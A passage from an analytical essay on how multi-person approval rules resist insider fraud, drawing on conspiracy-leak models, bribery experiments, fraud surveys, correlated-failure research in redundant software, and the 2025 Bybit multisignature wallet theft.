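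The estimates are too uncertain to settle how often small teams leak. Grimes deliberately uses the largest plausible headcounts, which makes q as low as possible. For the FBI he counts 500 people, although only 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Putting 28 into his formula raises q to about 0.0044, which gives the team of three a 12% chance of exposure in ten years. Hagen criticises the use of whole institutions as headcounts, but also points out that the sample leaves out secrets that never came out, so real conspirators may be more discreet than these three cases suggest.

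Hagen also reports an objection from the philosopher M Dentith that matters more for fraud, which is that none of the three exposures came from a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed misconduct at the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that the people who spoke out did at least work inside the institutions. A company should therefore consider everyone who could notice the fraud, including people who refused to join it. In the search model with plentiful candidates, an insider who recruits two accomplices has on average approached three other people who refused and said nothing, any of whom may still talk.

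A report must also reach someone who will act on it. According to Grimes, Whitehurst's superiors ignored several hundred letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. Only reports that lead to action should count towards r in the search model.

The timing of a leak matters too. Hagen cites David Coady's argument that an exposed conspiracy may still have succeeded, since many schemes need secrecy only for a while. If the finance officer and her accomplice take $10 million in a single payment, a confession two years later may put them in prison without recovering the money, whereas the same confession would stop an ongoing theft of $20,000 a month.

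Readers also discussed an error in the original model, under the heading "Basic mathematical flaw" in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). When the number of conspirators fell over time, the formula could give a falling probability that the secret had already come out, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time. The result for a team of constant size did not change.

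In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) explicitly assumes that a conspirator who has kept quiet for ten years is just as likely to talk in the following year as a new one. That seems doubtful for thieves, who may fall out over money or confess when they face charges for something else. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect that a second or third member will expose a fraud after it has begun. The stronger case for requiring more approvers is the risk the insider takes while recruiting them.

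### Choosing approvers at random

An insider who has recruited an accomplice can defeat a two-signature rule by having the accomplice sign the payment. Clark and Wilson's proposal to choose approvers at random makes this harder. Suppose a finance officer has recruited one of her four fellow officers, and a computer chooses the second signatory after she submits a payment. It picks her accomplice one time in four. If the computer instead chooses both signatories from all five officers, it picks the corrupt pair one time in ten, because five people form ten possible pairs.

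If two of n officers collude, the chance that random selection pairs them is 1/(n − 1) when it chooses only the second signatory and 2/(n(n − 1)) when it chooses both. For 20 officers, these chances are about 5% and 0.5%. If the pair makes one attempt every ten years and honest colleagues always refuse, random selection among five officers reduces the expected loss from $1 million a year to $250,000 with the first method and $100,000 with the second.

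This protection depends on when the selection takes place. Simon and Zurko describe a commercial security device, studied by Nash and Poland, that had two separate groups of authorising officers. Each day a manager chose one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed approval from one officer in each. Suppose each group had five members and the manager picked one from each at random. A corrupt pair with one member in each group would be on duty together on one day in 25, on average, and could wait for that day. They would have a 93% chance of at least one such day in 65 working days, or about three months. A corrupt manager could remove the delay by choosing them both.

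The company should therefore select the approvers only after the officer has committed to a particular payment. It also needs to investigate rejected payments. Otherwise, she could keep submitting false invoices, explain each rejection as a clerical error, and wait for the computer to pick her accomplice. To be certain of success on the first attempt, she would have to recruit all four colleagues.

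Random selection also helps against deception, because the officer can no longer try each colleague in turn. Under the 3-of-5 rule with p = 0.05, she must deceive two particular people, so her chance of success falls from 1.4% to 0.25% and the expected loss falls from $14,000 to $2,500 a year. Adding officers no longer makes deception easier, and it makes an existing accomplice less likely to be selected.

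## Evidence on recruiting accomplices

In the models so far, each colleague answers independently. People who decide together may behave differently, because they can talk, persuade each other and share the blame. Economists study this with bribery games, in which volunteers typically earn small sums by making deals that harm somebody else. Economists often call the two-person rule the "four-eyes principle".

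### One official or two

Schikora (2011) compared the two arrangements directly in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*. He recruited 192 people at the University of Munich and assigned each the role of briber or official. They kept the same anonymous partners for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned corruption.

In each round the briber had 12 units, worth five euro cents each, and could offer any number of them to the official. The experimenter tripled the offer. An official who rejected it kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted it kept the tripled amount and then decided whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and cost the public 24. If the official took the money but did no favour, the public lost only 4. In some sessions other participants stood in for the public,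 and in others a donation to Doctors Without Borders did.

Some officials decided alone, while others were paired and had to agree. In one version, each member of the pair received the full tripled bribe, so each had as much to gain as a single official. In another, the two split the bribe and the cost of the favour. The members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for one minute, and after that a single objection blocked the deal.

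With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two officials had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of going along, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded (0.25²). In the payment example, a clerk with a 25% chance of winning over any one approver costs the company an expected $250,000 a year when one approver must consent. With two approvers who decide independently, the expected loss would fall to $62,500. At Schikora's rates, it would rise to $470,000 if each received the full bribe, or $420,000 if they split it.

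Working in pairs must have made the officials more willing to agree, because like-mindedness alone cannot explain this. Two officials who always thought alike would both agree only as often as one official would, or 25% of the time.

Schikora also recorded the officials' separate first choices. In the version with full bribes, both officials favoured the deal from the start in 24% of cases and disagreed in another 32%. So about 40% of individual first choices were in favour, compared with the 25% success rate of officials who decided alone. If the first choices had been final, the veto would have limited corrupt deals to 24%, about the same as with one official. But 73% of the disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When the officials split the bribe, both favoured the deal from the start in 22% of cases, and 53% of disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. Even the first choices may reflect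 earlier persuasion, since the same two people met ten times.

### Why the pairs went along

Schikora's explanation is that two people reason better than one about how to profit from the arrangement. An official earns most in any single round by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return, but a cheated briber will probably stop paying, so returning the favour can earn more over ten rounds. An official who saw this could explain it to a partner who didn't. Pairs also rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did, and small bribes less often. Schikora estimates that a bribe of 2 units had a 15% chance of success with a single official and 9% with a pair, while a bribe of 8 units had a 56% chance with a single official and 72% with a pair.

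The messages fit this account. More than half of the 132 statements argued for a strategy, usually to keep the briber paying and occasionally to hold out for more. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned it, an argument for cooperating with the briber followed more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal.

The same explanation makes it harder to apply the result to honest approvers. An official who blocked the favour could still keep the bribe, so a veto could reflect either greed or honesty. Pairs were significantly more likely than single officials to deliver the favour, but not significantly more likely to accept the bribe. In a company, an approver usually gains nothing by refusing to sign, so refusals come mainly from honesty or fear, and a colleague's financial arguments may have less effect.

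The setting also favoured collusion. The officials could talk privately, nobody could report them, and a fixed cost of 4 units represented the risk of punishment. The most common bribe, 5 units, earned a single official 75 cents. The results for pairs come from only 16 pairs in the full-bribe version and 12 in the split version, although each pair made many decisions.

The most serious of these limits is probably that Schikora's reluctant officials could veto a deal but not report it. In the search model, that sets r to zero and removes the main danger of recruiting. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when the game included a monitor who might report and penalise it, which the paper attributes to people's belief that the monitor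 would expose them.

### Approvers who can talk

Other experiments on the two-person rule have produced conflicting results about whether it helps. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) had groups of three act as bribers and officials, and let each group's members discuss their decision. The replication file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students in Germany and China. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both roles and both countries, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany, while mixed-gender groups were the most corrupt in China.

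In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two bribers, who could not talk to each other, to agree before offering a bribe. The rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribery when the game was repeated.

In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noticed that the principle had failed where people could talk and helped where they could not. Horten tested this in an experiment with 177 people. A bribe succeeded only if both officials in a pair accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

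Without the chat, individual officials accepted 50% of bribes and both accepted 25% of the time, exactly as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individual officials accepted 52%, but both accepted 41% of the time instead of the expected 27%. Talking hardly changed how often individual officials accepted bribes, but it helped them settle on the same answer. Joint refusals also rose, from 25% to 38%.

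The second official stopped half of the bribes that the first would have accepted when the two could not chat, but only about a fifth (1 − 0.41/0.52) when they could. If a single official would also accept about half of all bribes, which Horten did not test, then two officials who can talk are still harder to bribe than one. In Schikora's experiment, two officials who could talk were easier to bribe than one.

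Horten's evidence is fairly weak. The participants received only snacks and drinks, so the sums in the game were imaginary. Bribers also made offers less often when the officials could talk (54% of the time, compared with 67% when they could not). Successful bribes therefore rose only from 17% to 22% of all opportunities, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Several other design differences could explain the disagreement. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side, while Schikora and Horten put one on the official's side. Schikora's officials could cheat the briber and Horten's could not, so Schikora's pairs had an extra trust problem. Schikora's pairs also stayed together, while Horten formed new ones each round. Repetition alone does not seem to produce collusion, since Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found fewer bribes only when people played repeatedly.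 Communication is the best-supported explanation. Horten suggested a cleaner test comparing a single official with two who can talk and two who cannot.

### Knowing each person's price

A briber who faces two officials may also not know what bribe each would accept. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found that the four-eyes rule significantly reduced corruption in their experiment, which they attribute to greater uncertainty. The benefit disappeared when the briber could use an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would take.

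A simple calculation, not taken from any study, shows why such knowledge matters more as the number of approvers grows. Suppose the finance officer has $100,000 to spend on bribes, and each colleague's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. If she doesn't know the prices, her best plan is to offer everyone an equal share. The chance that two colleagues both accept $50,000 is 0.5² = 25%. The chance that three colleagues all accept a third of the money is (1/3)³ ≈ 3.7%.

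If she does know the prices, she can pay each person exactly enough, and she succeeds whenever the prices add up to no more than $100,000. Her chance of success is then 50% with two approvers and 16.7% with three, which is 2 times and 4.5 times her chance without that knowledge. Knowing the price doesn't improve her chance against one approver, because she can offer the whole $100,000 without knowing it. Extra approvers still help the company in this calculation, whereas in the experiment the intermediary's information cancelled the whole benefit.

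### Sharing the blame

Someone who would never steal alone may still agree to help. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) compared bribery with embezzlement in games with identical outcomes. Three people began with 100 units each. In the bribery game, if a citizen offered a bribe and an official accepted it, those two ended with 120 units each and the third person with 60. In the embezzlement game, the official could produce the same result alone.

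Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to accept an offered bribe than to embezzle. The official made the final decision in both games, so the difference cannot come from a feeling that somebody else would decide. Verbel attributes it to shared responsibility. In a separate experiment, most participants rated corruption as very inappropriate, and their ratings of bribery and embezzlement did not differ significantly. A simpler explanation for the difference in behaviour may be that people find it awkward to turn down somebody who has just made them an offer.

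Either way, a company that judges its staff by how rarely they steal on their own may underestimate the chance that a colleague joins when asked (*a*). However, Verbel's games carried no risk of punishment, and an employee who might lose their career would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

### Losses by number of perpetrators

In records of real fraud, by contrast, the stakes are large but nobody controls the conditions. In ACFE's 2026 survey, losses rise steeply with the number of people involved. The last row of the table shows each group's estimated share of total losses, calculated by multiplying its mean loss by its number of cases.

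| | One perpetrator | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,050 | 373 | 631 |
| Lower quartile | $12,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| Median loss | $55,000 | $125,000 | $324,000 |
| Upper quartile | $250,000 | $580,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Mean loss | $696,000 | $1,490,000 | $2,798,000 |
| Share of all losses | 24% | 18% | 58% |

Frauds by two or more people make up 49% of these cases and 76% of the losses. ACFE suggests that this is partly because perpetrators can get around controls more easily when they work together. That is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if approval rules worked well.

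One reason is that a theft must be large to be worthwhile for a team. The median loss per perpetrator is $55,000 for people acting alone and $62,500 for pairs, so a pair takes about twice as much in total as one person. For teams of three or more, the median loss is at most $108,000 each, depending on the team's size. If people join only when their share justifies the risk, as the minimum-theft condition implies, small thefts by teams will be rare regardless of a company's controls.

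Another reason is that blocked attempts leave no record. Suppose that in some industry 100 people a year would each steal $1 million if they could do it alone, and ten others each take $50,000 from accounts that nobody checks. Without an approval rule, the industry loses $100.5 million a year and none of the cases involve collusion. The companies then require a second signature on large payments, and only ten of the 100 find an accomplice. Losses fall by about 90%, to $10.5 million. But in a survey of that industry, half of all frauds would now involve collusion, and these would account for 95% of the losses.

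Examiners may also find more perpetrators when the loss is larger, because they have more reason to look for accomplices after a $10 million fraud than after a $10,000 one.

Many of the accomplices could not have approved anything. When ACFE asked who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% vendors, 11% customers and 12% other people. A vendor who sends inflated invoices helps an insider deceive approvers who may themselves be honest. Median losses were highest, at $372,000, in cases involving customers, who typically have no approval to give. The median was $240,000 for cases involving vendors and $200,000 for those involving other employees.

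### Accomplices in bank fraud

Cummings and colleagues studied 67 insider frauds, mainly at banks. They counted 13 with accomplices, 40 without and 14 where it was unknown. Their report gives the share with accomplices as 16%, but that matches 13 of all 80 cases, including the frauds by outsiders. Among the 53 insider cases with a known answer, the share is 25%, not far below the 33% of frauds that involved collusion in ACFE's data for the United States and Canada.

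Only four of the 13 cases involved another employee, and three of those also involved outsiders. In the fourth, two employees with access to different pieces of intellectual property combined what they had. Most of the outside accomplices helped turn stolen customer information into money. Managers involved their subordinates in frauds, but mostly without the subordinates' knowledge.

Many of the insiders had sole control or could deceive the people around them, so they didn't need an inside accomplice. The low number of inside accomplices therefore doesn't show that colleagues are hard to recruit. A company that prevents sole control and this kind of deception may see fewer frauds but a larger share involving collusion.

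In one case, a man who ran an identity theft scheme offered a bank's branch manager $1,000 for each customer account he disclosed. The manager refused at first, but his father, who had met the man in prison, eventually persuaded him. Over three months the manager passed on the details of 25 customers, and the thieves stole $228,000. In the search model, a silent refusal is final. Here, as in Schikora's experiment, a reluctant person gave in to someone he knew, so a persistent recruiter may have better odds than the model implies.

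An earlier study by the US Secret Service and CERT (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) covered 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002, including sabotage and theft of information as well as fraud. In 85% of them, somebody else knew at least part of what the insider was planning or doing. People who took part or stood to benefit knew in 74% of the incidents, co-workers in 22%, friends in 13% and family members in 9%.

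This is consistent with the later finding on collusion, because people can know about a crime, or gain from it, without helping to commit it. But it suggests that insiders who tell others are often not reported, so r can be low. The sample exaggerates this, because when a colleague reports a plan early enough to prevent the incident, the case never enters the study. Colleagues do report fraud that is already under way. In ACFE's survey, tips exposed 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

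### Are approvals useless against collusion?

Some experts doubt that approval rules can deal with collusion. Sridhar Ramamoorti, an accountancy professor at Kennesaw State University, told a conference in New York that segregation of duties is useless when employees collude, according to the Risk.net article *OpRisk North America*. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* lists the four-eyes principle among six anti-corruption measures that can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

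The main purpose of the approval rule is to make an insider recruit the approvers she needs. In the first example of the search model, needing a single accomplice stopped three-quarters of attempts. Ramamoorti's claim is true of an insider who has already recruited every approver, because nobody is left to refuse.

Requiring several approvers can also help when an insider has recruited some of them but not all. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a finance officer with one accomplice among the approvers still needs a third signature. If she has a 0.05 chance of deceiving each of the other three officers and can try them all, she succeeds 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the time. That is about ten times her chance by deception alone, but the rule still blocks 86% of her attempts. If her only accomplice is a supplier, she still needs signatures from two colleagues.

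Lambsdorff's stronger possibility, that a second approver can make matters worse, requires two people together to consent more often than one would alone. Schikora observed this, and Frank and colleagues found the same tendency in larger groups. In both experiments, the people who had to agree could discuss the decision first. If a first refusal had been final in Schikora's experiment, the second approver would have done little good but no harm. Most companies cannot stop colleagues from talking, but they can record each decision separately and investigate any refusal.

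## When sophistication weakens every approver at once

The calculations for independent approvers each used a single chance that an approval would fail, as if every insider were equally capable. A real company faces insiders of very different ability and does not know which of them will try to steal. Even if the approvers are honest and never speak to each other, an insider who forges invoices well enough to fool one approver can probably fool the next.

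### Averaging over insiders

Suppose 90% of attempted thefts come from weak insiders, who have a 0.01 chance of getting past each approver, and 10% come from strong insiders, who have a 0.5 chance. For any one insider, the approvers still decide independently. The average chance of getting past one approver is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

A company that knew only this average would put the chance of getting past two approvers at 0.059² = 0.0035. The true figure is

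0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251,

or about seven times as much. With three approvers it is 0.0125 instead of 0.0002. The table applies these chances to the payment example.

| Outside approvals | Expected loss if every insider were average | Actual expected loss | Share due to strong insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 | $59,000 | $59,000 | 85% |
| 2 | $3,500 | $25,100 | 99.6% |
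| 3 | $200 | $12,500 | 99.99% |

The error always goes in this direction. Let S be the sophistication of whoever makes the next attempt, and let E stand for the average over attempts. Then

E[p(S)ᵐ] ≥ (E[p(S)])ᵐ.

To prove it, write μ for the average E[p(S)]. The curve xᵐ bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at μ, which means that

p(S)ᵐ ≥ μᵐ + m · μᵐ⁻¹ · (p(S) − μ).

Averaging both sides gives the result, since the last term vanishes because p(S) − μ is zero on average. With two or more approvers, the two sides of the result are equal only if every insider has the same p.

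The first approval is also evidence that the insider is strong. Of the attempts that get past the first approver, 85% come from strong insiders, so the second approver lets through 42.5%. The second approver is as careful as the first but sees harder cases, so a company that compared their records might wrongly conclude that the second was careless.

The 10% in this example is a share of attempts, not of staff. If strong insiders also steal more, they account for an even larger share of the expected loss, which becomes λ · E[G(S) · p(S)ᵐ]. If a weak insider takes $1 million and a strong one takes $10 million, strong insiders cause 53% of the expected loss with no approvers and 98% with one.

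### How skill and approvals interact

For an insider of known sophistication, one more approver multiplies the expected loss by p(s). It therefore removes 99% of the loss expected from a weak insider but only half of the loss expected from a strong one. The strong insider is 50 times as likely to succeed as the weak one against one approver, 2,500 times against two and 125,000 times against three. Taking logarithms of the basic formula shows the interaction exactly:

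log L = log λ + log G(s) + m · log p(s).

Skill that increases the size of a theft raises the expected loss by the same proportion however many approvers are required, but the effect of skill at obtaining approvals grows with the number required, m. A 1% rise in p raises the loss by about m%. If approvers become slightly careless and p rises by 10%, the expected loss rises by 10% with one approver, 21% with two and 33% with three.

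In dollars, the effect usually runs the other way. The slope of L with respect to p is λ · G · m · pᵐ⁻¹, and one more approver changes it to λ · G · (m + 1) · pᵐ. The new slope is steeper only if

p > m / (m + 1),

which means above one half when a company moves from one approver to two, and above two thirds when it moves from two to three. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the expected loss grows by $10,000 a year with one approver and by $300 with two. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, it grows by $100,000 with one approver and by $130,000 with two. A second approver therefore makes a mistaken estimate of p less costly when p is small, and more costly when the insider can fool most people.

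### Failures that all approvers share

The strong insider in this example still has to win over each approver separately. Sometimes one cause defeats all of them at once, such as a false display that shows everyone a harmless payment, or a common superior who tells them all to sign. Let c be the chance of such a shared failure. The insider's chance of success is then

c + (1 − c) · pᵐ,

which cannot fall below c however many approvers the company adds. With c = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the expected loss in the payment example is $59,500 a year with one approver, $12,475 with two and $10,124 with three. No number of approvers can bring it below $10,000. When independent approvals from all five officers were necessary, the clerk's expected theft came to 31 cents a year. A shared failure chance of just one in a thousand raises that to about $1,000.

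The formula is an extreme case of averaging over insiders, in which p equals 1 on a share c of attempts. Each new approver halves the loss from an insider whose p is 0.5, but does not reduce the loss from attempts that no approver would stop. c may also depend on sophistication. If only the strong tenth of insiders know how to falsify the display, and they succeed half the time, c averages 0.05 and the expected loss cannot fall below $50,000 a year.

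Nuclear engineers use a similar model for backup equipment. In the "beta factor" model described by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. If each approver fails 5% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, c is 0.005. Two approvers then fail together about 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent.

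The beta factor model ignores causes that defeat some components but not others. For its own plant models, the NRC uses a more detailed model that estimates from past events how often a failure involves exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. The agency still considers the beta factor model useful where data on shared failures are scarce, as they probably are at a company with few recorded approval failures.

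### The same problem in software

The averaging result comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few ordinary programs could together form an extremely reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

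E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where the variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Replacing inputs with attempted thefts and programs with approvers turns θ into p and gives the result for two approvers. In the two-group example, the variance is 0.0216 and the square of the average only 0.0035.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, and a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average version fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. Reaching a failure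 rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen.

Their analysis of majority voting also applies to a clerk who needs two signatures out of three, or three out of five. Suppose strong insiders have a p of 0.6 instead of 0.5, which raises the average to 0.069. If every insider were average, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 would cut the clerk's chance of success from 1.4% to 0.3%. With the two groups, the same change raises the chance from 6.5% to 6.8%, because weak clerks almost never succeed under either rule and strong ones succeed slightly more often under 3-of-5. If the company kept adding officers and requiring a majority, the chance would approach 10%, the strong insiders' share of attempts.

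### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

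Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

The published counts also cover pairs of programs, the closest equivalent of two approvers who must both fail. An average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and an average pair failed together on 13. If failures were independent, that number would be less than one. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% overall. The second program therefore helped much less than it would have if failures were independent, but the pair still failed together only about one fiftieth as often as a single program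 failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of numerical analysis, not to the specification. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Similarly, approvers who work in different offices may overlook the same problems.

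The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of inaccuracy. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later partially replicated the experiment with a different task and also found that the versions did not fail independently.

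A particular group of approvers may be unreliable even if groups are more reliable on average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that systems using a majority vote among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but that some trios were considerably less reliable than some individual programs. A company likewise cannot assume that its three approvers are better than one very careful person.

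### Approvers with different weaknesses

Keeping approvers apart does not make them independent if the same insiders are hard for all of them to detect. But a company can choose approvers who find different insiders difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. Translated into approvals, the chance that two approvers A and B both fail is

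E[p_A · p_B] = E[p_A] · E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if insiders who tend to fool A also tend to fool B. It is negative if insiders who are good at fooling one are bad at fooling the other, and the pair is then harder to fool than two independent approvers would be.

Suppose a manager judges payments by talking to whoever requests them, and an accountant judges them by checking the documents. Half of all insiders are persuaders, who have a 50% chance of fooling the manager and a 2% chance of fooling the accountant. The other half are forgers, for whom these chances are reversed. Each approver alone lets through 26% of attempts. If two approvals are required, two such managers let through 12.5% of attempts, two approvers who each err independently 26% of the time let through 6.8%, and the manager and the accountant together let through 1%.

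Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. One reason to doubt it for approvers is that some sophisticated insiders can both persuade and forge. If a tenth of insiders have a 0.5 chance of getting past each approver, and the rest are evenly split as before, the manager and accountant let through 3.4% of attempts, and that tenth makes nearly three quarters of those. Two managers would let through far more, 13.8%. Variety helps as long as the approvers' weaknesses differ, even without a negative covariance.

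However, a manager and an accountant can be worse than two managers if the accountant is too lenient. An accountant who approved 80% of attempts regardless of who made them would, together with the manager, let through 21% of the original mix of persuaders and forgers, more than two managers would. The company must also require one approval of each kind, because if any two officers will do, a persuader can ask two managers.

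Littlewood and colleagues point out that under majority rules, variety in the officers' weaknesses can even do harm. Suppose 70% of clerks can fool nobody, and the other 30% divide equally into three types, each of which can fool a different two of the three officers. Each officer then lets through 20% of clerks. If all three officers had the same weakness, 20% of clerks would succeed, but with these different weaknesses, a 2-of-3 rule lets through all 30%.

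Strict separation of approvers also has a drawback. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, observe that communication between programming teams can spread mistakes but also correct them, so complete isolation is not always best. An approver who spots a forged invoice should be able to warn the others, even though a persuasive insider's story could spread through the same channel.

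### When the attacker chooses the method

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability models can apply to deliberate attacks because the owner does not know who will attack or how, and the attacker does not fully know the defences. They are responding to some security specialists who reject such models because thieves, unlike program inputs, try to cause failures.

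They apply the covariance formula to two systems for detecting computer intrusions, and suggest measuring each system separately for each type of attack. A company could test its approvers in the same way, with forged invoices, altered bank details and urgent requests in a director's name. Two approvers cannot both fail more often than the better of them fails alone, so

chance that both fail ≤ Σ P(type i) · min(p_A,i , p_B,i),

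where p_A,i is approver A's failure chance against attacks of type i. For the persuaders and forgers, this gives a maximum of 2% without assuming that the approvers are independent. Adding the versatile tenth raises it to 6.8%. An overall test would show only that each approver lets through about a quarter of attempts, and would miss the advantage of combining them.

The main weakness of applying ideas from software to insiders is that insiders can change their methods in response to the controls. If every persuader learned to forge documents as well as the forgers, and every forger learned to persuade, the manager and the accountant would let through 25% of attempts instead of 1%. The company would have to repeat its tests as the mix of attacks changed.

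Littlewood and Strigini also show that extra barriers do not always multiply an attacker's work. If N servers have different passwords, guessing all of them takes about N times the effort of guessing one, but if all the servers contain the same hidden back door, the additional servers add almost no work.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate the value of separate barriers for a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and acts on the majority. An attacker must control two channels to feed it false readings. Let τ be the number of keys the attacker can afford to try, as a fraction of all the possible keys for one channel. If the channels share a key, the chance of success is τ. If their keys differ, the best strategy is to work on one channel until its key turns up and spend whatever effort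 remains on another. The first key is equally likely to turn up at any point, so for τ up to 1 the chance of finding two keys is approximately

∫₀^τ (τ − r) dr = τ² / 2,

where r is the effort spent on the first key. An attacker with τ = 0.2 finds one key 20% of the time and two keys 2% of the time, half as often as the 4% that p² would give, because effort spent on one key is not available for the other. With τ = 1, the attacker is certain to find one key and has an even chance of finding two. With τ = 2, both are certain. A second key, like a second approver, therefore helps most when the first is already hard to defeat.

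An insider who must prepare a different deception for each approver faces a similar limit. But Gashi and colleagues assume that finding one key does not help in finding the next, whereas an insider can show the same forged invoice to every approver. If it fools all the approvers whenever it fools one, the insider's chance of success stays at 20% instead of falling to 2%. The company can have approvers check different things, such as the delivery record and the supplier's bank details, so that one forgery is not enough.

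Gashi and colleagues also consider hidden flaws in the encryption products. Suppose five products are on the market and an attacker knows a fatal flaw in one of them. If the designer picks one product at random for all three channels, the attacker has a 20% chance of being able to both read and forge the messages. With three different products, the attacker can never use the flaw to forge a majority, but has a 60% chance of being able to read at least one channel. Using different products then reduces the overall risk only if forgery would cause more than twice as much loss as eavesdropping.

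A company that approves the release of confidential records faces the same trade-off. Requiring three people to read a file before it leaves makes it harder to get an unauthorised release through the official process. It also gives each of them a chance to copy the file without anyone else's approval.

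## Approvals given without real checking

An approval looks the same whether or not the approver checked the payment. An attacker who can get people to sign without looking, or who controls what they see, may therefore collect every required approval without an accomplice.

The clearest examples come from cryptocurrency firms. Many keep their money in a "multi-signature wallet", software that enforces a k-of-n rule exactly. Completed transfers usually can't be reversed.

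### Genuine signatures on false transactions

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), this was the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then, and the wallet needed at least three signers. The attackers had apparently compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the approval software, according to an interim report by the security firm Sygnia that Bybit published and The Block summarises in *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Sygnia found no sign that the attack began in Bybit's systems, CTech reports. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said that the signers' screens showed a legitimate transaction while their signing devices received a different one. The thieves used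 the three valid signatures they obtained this way to take control of the wallet, according to the security firm CertiK.

The false display was a shared failure, since a fourth signer looking at the same screen would have seen the same harmless payment. But each signer could also have checked the transaction on the separate device that stored their signing key. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM reports that they approved it without verifying its full details there.

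More signers would have helped much only if they were likely to check the device. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of checking it and noticing the problem, independently of the others. Three signers would all miss the theft 86% of the time (0.95³), and ten would all miss it 60% of the time. A single signer with a 90% chance of noticing the problem would miss it only 10% of the time.

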